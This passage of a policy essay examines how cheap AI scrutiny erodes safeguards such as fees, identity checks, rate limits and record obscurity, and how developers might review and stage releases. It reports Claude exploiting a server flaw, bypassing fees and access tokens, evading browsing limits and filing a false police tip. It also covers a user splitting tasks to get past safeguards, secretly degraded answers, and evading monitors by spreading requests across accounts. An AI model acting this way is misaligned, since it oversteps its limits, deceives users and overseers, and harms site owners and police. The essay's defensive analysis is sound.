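Charging a fee is the obvious substitute for effort when the problem is too many submissions. From 2013 to 2017, workers in Great Britain had to pay £390 or £1,200 to take a single claim against an employer to a full tribunal hearing. The number of claims fell by about two-thirds. One aim was to discourage weak claims, but the UK Supreme Court noted that the share of successful claims went down, and in 2017 it ruled the fees unlawful. Many claims were for small sums, so even workers with a strong case could expect to lose money.

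A much smaller fee might stop a flood of submissions. At $5 each, the 5,000 AI-written objections that could paralyze a planning office would cost their sender $25,000. The $5 would hardly matter to a tenant claiming a $600 deposit, but it might matter to a neighbor who objects to a building out of public spirit, because he gains nothing personally even if he wins.

A refundable deposit is fairer to honest senders. Candidates for the UK Parliament pay £500 and lose it only if they get less than 5% of the vote. An office could return a $20 deposit unless the submission was plainly worthless. Someone with a 95% chance of getting it back would lose $1 on average, while someone with a 5% chance would lose $19. But senders still need to have the $20 up front, and an official has to read each submission to decide who gets a refund.

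A cap limits how much each person can submit without charging them a fee. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, has limited each lead scientist to six grant applications a year since September 2025. One scientist had submitted more than 40 in a single round. A cap like this, or STOC's limit of five papers per author, prevents one person from taking up a large share of the reviewers' time. It doesn't help if thousands of new people each send one application, or if one person can apply under thousands of false identities.

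### Proving that a sender is one person

*Proof of personhood* is meant to show that an account belongs to a distinct person without revealing who that person is. The company World, formerly Worldcoin, scans a person's irises, checks that they haven't enrolled before and gives them a digital credential. The holder can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that they are a person who hasn't used up their quota there. In the third part of the FAI essay, written in 2023, Hammond expected that many online platforms would come to require something similar.

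The credential doesn't prove that its holder wrote the text, and holders can rent it out. If a student charges $20 for the use of a credential that allows five submissions, a spammer pays $4 for each. The credential then works like a submission fee paid to the student. Requiring the credential also burdens people who can't reach a scanner or don't want a company to scan their eyes. Spain's data protection authority ordered Worldcoin to stop collecting eye-scan data in March 2024.

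Checking people's legal identity is simpler but more dangerous. From 2007, South Korea made large websites verify commenters' identities to reduce abuse. Commenters lost much of their anonymity, but by the regulator's count, malicious comments fell only from 13.9% to 13.0% of the total in the first year. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users from one company that ran popular websites. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012.

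### Slowing searches down

Delay is a good defense when an attacker needs a great many attempts. Apple designs its iPhones so that each guess at a passcode takes about 80 milliseconds of computation on the phone itself. A code of six lowercase letters or digits has 36^6, or about 2.2 billion, possible values, so trying them all would take

2.2 billion × 0.08 seconds ≈ 5.5 years

The phone's owner never notices the delay, and a thief can't avoid it by using a faster computer because the guessing has to happen on the phone itself.

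A court could try the same with its public records by making each lookup take ten seconds. Copying five million files would take one account about 19 months, while a tenant checking a landlord would wait ten seconds. But a company with 1,000 accounts could copy everything in 14 hours, so the delay works only if the court can limit accounts to one per person. The delay also wouldn't protect anyone from a stalker, who needs only one file.

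### Searching first

An institution can also attack its own records before a stranger does. The US Census Bureau publishes tables rather than individual answers. Before it released the 2020 results, its researchers tested whether the 2010 tables concealed people's identities. Using only those tables, they reconstructed a record of the age, sex, race, ethnicity and location of each of the 308.7 million people counted, though many records contained mistakes. They then matched the records to commercial data and correctly identified 52 million people, or about 17%.

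The Bureau therefore added small random errors to most of its 2020 tables. These errors hardly matter for a large city but can seriously distort the figures for a village. The search was expensive and needed rare skills. AI should make such tests affordable for a town council that wants to publish its planning files, or for a tax authority that wants to try something like *Shelter Check* on a draft law. As with an anonymous draft, though, passing a test today doesn't guarantee safety against later models.

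### Whom the new friction shuts out

All these barriers affect some people more than others. A week's delay means little to a company with lawyers but could be too long for a family facing eviction. A fee is hardest on people without money, and an identity check on people without documents. Institutions can help by waiving fees or letting people apply in person, but spammers can pose as people who qualify for these exceptions, and checking who qualifies takes staff time.

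Anonymity is the hardest thing to protect in this way. A hospital with 2,000 employees might have an anonymous line for reporting unsafe practices. If someone floods it with AI-written complaints, the hospital may ask staff to log in with a credential that proves they work there but hides their names. Even if the cryptography works perfectly, the hospital's network records could show that only 12 people used the login page that week, leaving a manager who wants to find the nurse who complained with 12 suspects instead of 2,000. The hospital could restore the nurse's cover by making everyone log in every week, whether or not they have something to report, though this would be a small nuisance to the other 1,999.

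## How should AI developers plan for these failures?

Courts and hospitals usually discover that an old protection has stopped working after somebody has got past it. An AI developer can often know sooner, because it can measure what a model does and what each task costs before releasing it. The developer could use that time to warn people, but developers normally test for other kinds of harm.

### Why misuse tests miss the problem

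In an ordinary misuse test, testers pretend to be criminals and ask a model for something dangerous, such as help making a nerve agent. They record whether it refuses and, if it doesn't, whether the answer would let a novice do an expert's work.

Summarizing someone's posts, searching the web for a matching career and comparing two profiles are each harmless requests, but Lermen and colleagues showed that together they are enough to find the person behind a pseudonym. Li, who tried to identify the scientists in Anthropic's interviews before Lermen and colleagues did, split the work into innocent-looking tasks to get past the model's safeguards.

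Comparing the model with human experts wouldn't reveal the problem either. Lermen and colleagues point out that their models used the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, and mainly made the work cheaper. A tester could therefore truthfully report that the model gave investigators no new ability. But the team's agent experiments covered about 430 people for less than $2,000. Human investigators would have cost about $65,000, assuming three hours per person at $50 an hour. To catch this difference in cost, testers would have to measure the price of a successful result and estimate how many people would want one at that price.

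### What the safety frameworks cover

The largest developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they take when a model has one. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and for automated research. Anthropic leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model that spring because it was skilled at finding software flaws. A developer can therefore act on a danger its framework doesn't cover, although it hasn't committed to doing so.

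Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers cyberattacks, weapons, large-scale manipulation, automated research and AI systems that escape human control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach. In August it applied the framework to Astra, a model it was about to release, and announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical cyber abilities.

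Two of the three companies watch for attacks on unread code, at least when the damage could be severe, but none has a category for deanonymization or for searches through public records. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Deanonymization is plausible, measurable, and irreversible, and it is arguably novel when it costs a few dollars a person. It would probably fail on severity, because the harm is spread over many people who each lose a job or a friendship, and there is no agreed way to add up such losses.

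Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants developers to track selective prosecution and "social credit" as well as mass deanonymization. Giving his own opinion in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, he says he is confident that researchers could learn to measure such risks, given enough time. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf says Anthropic's policy has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that existing models do.

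Anthropic says in the policy that it wants to keep the document focused on the worst risks. This is reasonable, since a list of every possible harm would get little attention. But it leaves the harms discussed here to a usage policy, which sets out what each customer may do. Although a usage policy can forbid stalking, it can't help a court that doesn't know its old files have become easy to search.

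### A review before release

A developer could look for such cases in five steps. The example below uses invented figures and an invented model, Heron, which is unusually good at reading machine instructions and handwriting.

1. *List the safeguards that assume a scrutiny cost.* Heron's developer asks security researchers, court clerks and journalists which protections would fail if a competent person looked closely for free. They name three that Heron might affect: the built-in software of old routers and cameras, anonymous reviews of employers on a jobs website, and handwritten court files that courts have scanned and put online.
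2. *Estimate the new cost.* The team tries Heron on devices it owns, on reviews by volunteers and on a sample of court files. It counts failed attempts and the time that people spend checking what Heron flags.
3. *Find who is newly exposed.* These are the targets whose expected return to a searcher lies between the new cost and the old one. Suppose an employer would pay $200 to identify a critic and has a one-in-ten chance of success. The expected return is $20, so the search made no sense at $120 but does at $5.

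| | Router and camera models | Employer reviews | Court files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of targets | 2,000 | 500,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Cost per target for a person | $15,000 | $120 | $15 |
| Cost per target for Heron | $120 | $2 | $0.20 |
| Added cost of human checking | None; Heron tests its own findings | $3 (10% flagged, $30 each) | $0.20 (2% flagged, $10 each) |
| New scrutiny cost | $120 | $5 | $0.40 |
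| Targets newly worth examining | 1,200 | 60,000 | 90,000 |

4. *Warn those who can repair.* For 900 of the 1,200 device models, the maker still exists and can write an update within four months. The other 300 have no maker, so the developer tells internet providers, which can block some attacks or ask customers to replace the device. The courts can take the scans offline in a week. The jobs website can remove dates and job titles from its reviews, though other people have already copied many of them.
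5. *Decide on access.* The developer gives Heron to the device makers first and to the public four months later. That delay also covers the courts. It doesn't help the reviewers, because their words are already out, so the developer limits how many people one account can try to identify. After four months it checks how many of the 900 updates exist before it opens access.

The figures in the bottom row are the weakest, because nobody has a reliable survey of what employers would pay to identify their critics. The team should repeat the calculation with returns ten times higher and ten times lower, and then with a lower price for Heron. If the model's price fell by 90%, examining a device would cost $12 instead of $120, but examining a review would still cost $3.20, because most of that cost is now a person's time.

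The choice of baseline also matters, because small changes can add up. Seven successive AI models that each halved the cost of examining a device would cut it from $15,000 to about $117. Each would expose only some of the 1,200 device models, and each developer could say that its own release had changed little. Bankston and Soltani's tenfold rule for judges has the same weakness. Google measures its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic measures part of one of its weapons thresholds against the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline like either of these would suit the review. But Google may also take into account that other public models can do the same thing with weaker protections, which would again let small changes add up.

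The finished list would be useful to criminals, so the developer couldn't publish it until people had repaired the safeguards on it. It would also be incomplete, because safeguards of this kind often have no owner and there may be nobody to suggest them.

### Giving defenders a head start

*Differential access* means giving defenders a new capability earlier or more fully than the general public. The largest trial so far began in April 2026, when Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos. It instead gave access through Project Glasswing to what Willison describes as a very restricted set of partners.

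In the first six weeks, as described earlier, people found flaws much faster than they fixed them. Selected partners can search their own code and a lot of open-source code, but most of the repairs have to be made by maintainers who aren't partners and didn't ask for the findings. Paying for maintainers' time as well would probably have made better use of those weeks.

In June, about two months after Glasswing began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September Google also withheld a model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program.

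Wiz had already used Argon in August to find the PHP flaws. This is a good argument for early access, because Wiz was honest and told the maintainers within days. But the patch came 58 days after the warning, even though people treated the repair as urgent, so two months of restricted access would have barely covered that one repair.

### How long an adaptation buffer lasts

In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member Helen Toner introduced the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between a capability first appearing in the most advanced AI systems and becoming widely available. She argues that permanently stopping a capability from spreading would require intrusive controls over who may build and run AI, so governments and companies should use the buffer to prepare.

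Open-weight models limit the buffer because they trail the best closed models by months. If one matches Mythos eight months after Mythos first appeared, Anthropic's restrictions will no longer protect anyone from attackers who can run it. At Glasswing's early pace of about 100 patches every six weeks, maintainers would have fixed about 580 flaws by then, well under half of the 1,500 or more serious ones that people had already confirmed in May. The pace has probably increased since, because repairs start slowly, but so has the number of findings.

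How far open models trail also depends on the task. In the tests described earlier, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro stole almost as much from faulty smart contracts as GPT-5.5 did, while a different DeepSeek model was far worse than Fable 5.2 at identifying anonymous reviewers. A single estimate of the lag would therefore be wrong for most safeguards.

A safeguard that depends on attention can also survive after everyone has the capability to get past it, as long as using that capability costs more than the target is worth. Suppose examining a target costs $50 when a model first manages it, and the expected return is $2. The price has to fall 25-fold for an attack to break even. That would take about 15 months at the 13-fold yearly rate that Roodman and Bye measured, or about nine months at the 75-fold rate they found just after a capability appears. A target with an expected return of $60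 is worth attacking as soon as strangers can use the model. The least valuable targets have the most extra time, but their owners are also the least likely to know that they should be using it.

### Refusals and monitoring

A model can refuse a direct request to identify the author of a post, but a user who splits the job into smaller requests may never make that one. Refusal works best where the last step can't be disguised, such as a request for a working exploit against a named company's server.

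Secret limits are worse than open ones. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it planned to secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing rival AI models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the outcry and quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the plan "appalling". Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic soon dropped the covert limits. If a developer secretly limited searches for software flaws, a maintainer who got a clean result couldn't tell whether the code was safe or the developer had weakened the search.

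Developers can also look for patterns across many requests. Barak argues that a monitor doesn't have to be perfect to stop mass surveillance, because such a program has to make so many requests. Suppose a monitor recognizes only one bad request in 1,000. An account that makes 10,000 of them has a chance of escaping of

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.005%

But if the same person uses 1,000 accounts for ten requests each, the monitor catches only about 10 of the accounts. The developer therefore has to investigate its customers to work out which accounts belong to the same person. The developer also can't see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

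AI has made this kind of monitoring practical. After finding that Claude had broken into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its own testing and training. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a simple scan first picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. A person spending five minutes on each would have needed about 380 years of full-time work. The search found the four break-ins Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it overlooked a set of tests that had internet access. That break-in happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

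Customers' conversations are more sensitive than a company's own tests. Anthropic keeps traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days. The website TokenKarma accepts that this may be necessary for reviewing abuse, but also reports that security teams routinely paste confidential material into models, and that Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the new retention rule. A thief, a curious employee or an agency with a warrant would want to search a month of stored conversations. Deleting each conversation immediately would remove that risk, but the developer then couldn't look for patterns that take weeks to appear.

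A developer might reduce this conflict by storing counts instead of text. It could record that an account had tried to identify 4,000 people this month, without storing their names or what the user wrote. That count would stand out because few people have a legitimate reason to identify even ten strangers. The method works only for harms the developer thought to count beforehand, and an investigator would have no text to check before closing the account.

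### Judging the setting and the law

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of *contextual integrity* is a better guide for models than whether information is secret. On this view, people expect their information to be passed on only in ways that fit the setting where they shared it. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not an employer. To judge a request, a model would consider who the information is about, who would receive it, where it came from and what the receiver had agreed to.

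This suits practical obscurity well, because a fact can be public and still be out of place in a new list. An agent asked to check a builder's license could report the license and leave out the builder's divorce, even if the same search turned up both. A plain instruction to protect privacy already helps, as Ko and colleagues found, but it can make a model less useful. Training might give a better balance. However, the model has only the user's description of the setting, and a stalker can claim to be organizing a school reunion.

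Proposals to make agents follow the purpose of the law, such as those in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, face a similar difficulty. An agent that respected a rule's purpose would decline to send 5,000 invented objections to a planning office, but it might also let down a tenant whose best defense is that the landlord's notice had the wrong date. Courts let people rely on technicalities like that, and a tenant would want a lawyer who used them. US tax law offers a compromise. Human advisers can often avoid a penalty for a doubtful position if it has a reasonable basis and the tax return discloses it. An agent could follow the same rule and prepare an aggressive scheme only when the user agrees to report it.

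Some abuses would look lawful even to a careful agent. Barak imagines the leaders of a tax authority staffed by AI ordering audits of their political enemies. Each audit could be proper on its own, and an agent that starts afresh with every task may have no way to learn how its superiors chose the names. A human auditor who reads the news and talks to colleagues may notice the pattern. To detect this kind of abuse, whoever runs the agents would have to show the whole list to some of them or to an outside inspector.

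### Claude on real websites

Agents can also strain these safeguards when nobody intends any harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases from the company's testing and daily work. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody's server and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. It also bypassed fee and access-token requirements for data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

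Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. A small fee or an awkward form protects a website because most visitors give up, but an agent that treats each obstacle as part of the task keeps going. The barriers proposed in the last section will therefore work less well against agents unless software fully enforces them.

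The best-known case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, which claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." Most people given those instructions would have known not to invent evidence about a murder.

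The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the police criticized the delay. Anthropic has since changed its training and switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it trusts its monitoring to catch such behavior.

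The company considers the real-world impact minimal, which seems fair for the cases it has found. But a list of examples can't show how often agents behave like this, and the developer was looking for these. The police case also doesn't fit the model of scrutiny used so far, in which people act only if they expect to gain more than they give up. Nobody gained anything from the false tip. People seldom send pointless tips because it takes time and could get them into trouble, but neither reason stopped Claude. If agents visited a million pages with forms and wrongly submitted one form in 10,000, they would send 100 false messages that nobody wanted to send.

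### The case for fewer limits

Critics of restrictions argue that they mostly burden defenders. A criminal can lie about who he is, split up his requests or use an open-weight model, while a volunteer who maintains a file-copying tool will usually accept the refusal. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula shows when the critics are right. The table applies it to a program that has 10 flaws and whose defenders repair every flaw they find.

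| Policy | Attackers find | Defenders find and repair | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Same limits for everyone | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Limits with exemptions for defenders | 4 | 5 | 2.0 |

In this invented case, limits that apply to everyone make the program less safe than no limits. Anthropic's policy already exempts trusted users from some of its filters against weapons misuse, and trusted access for security work follows the same idea. But someone has to decide who counts as a defender. A large bank can prove its identity in an afternoon, but a pseudonymous volunteer may have to give up the pseudonym, and a hospital with no security staff won't apply for access.

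Some critics would rather let society adapt. Lermen and colleagues call for new privacy norms and website policies, because the posts that identify people also make online communities worth having. Google's framework also relies on adaptation. It recommends only moderate security for a model that could greatly help cyberattackers, partly because automated defenses and "social adaptation" could limit the damage if someone stole the model.

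Adaptation has worked for browsers, but it is much slower for a town council with 40 years of scanned files and comes too late for someone who wrote a frank review in 2020. People also can't adapt until they know what has changed, and a council clerk has no reason to test each new model on the town's archive. Adaptation would go faster if developers did the first four steps of the review and sent out the warnings, even if they then released the model to everyone on the same day.
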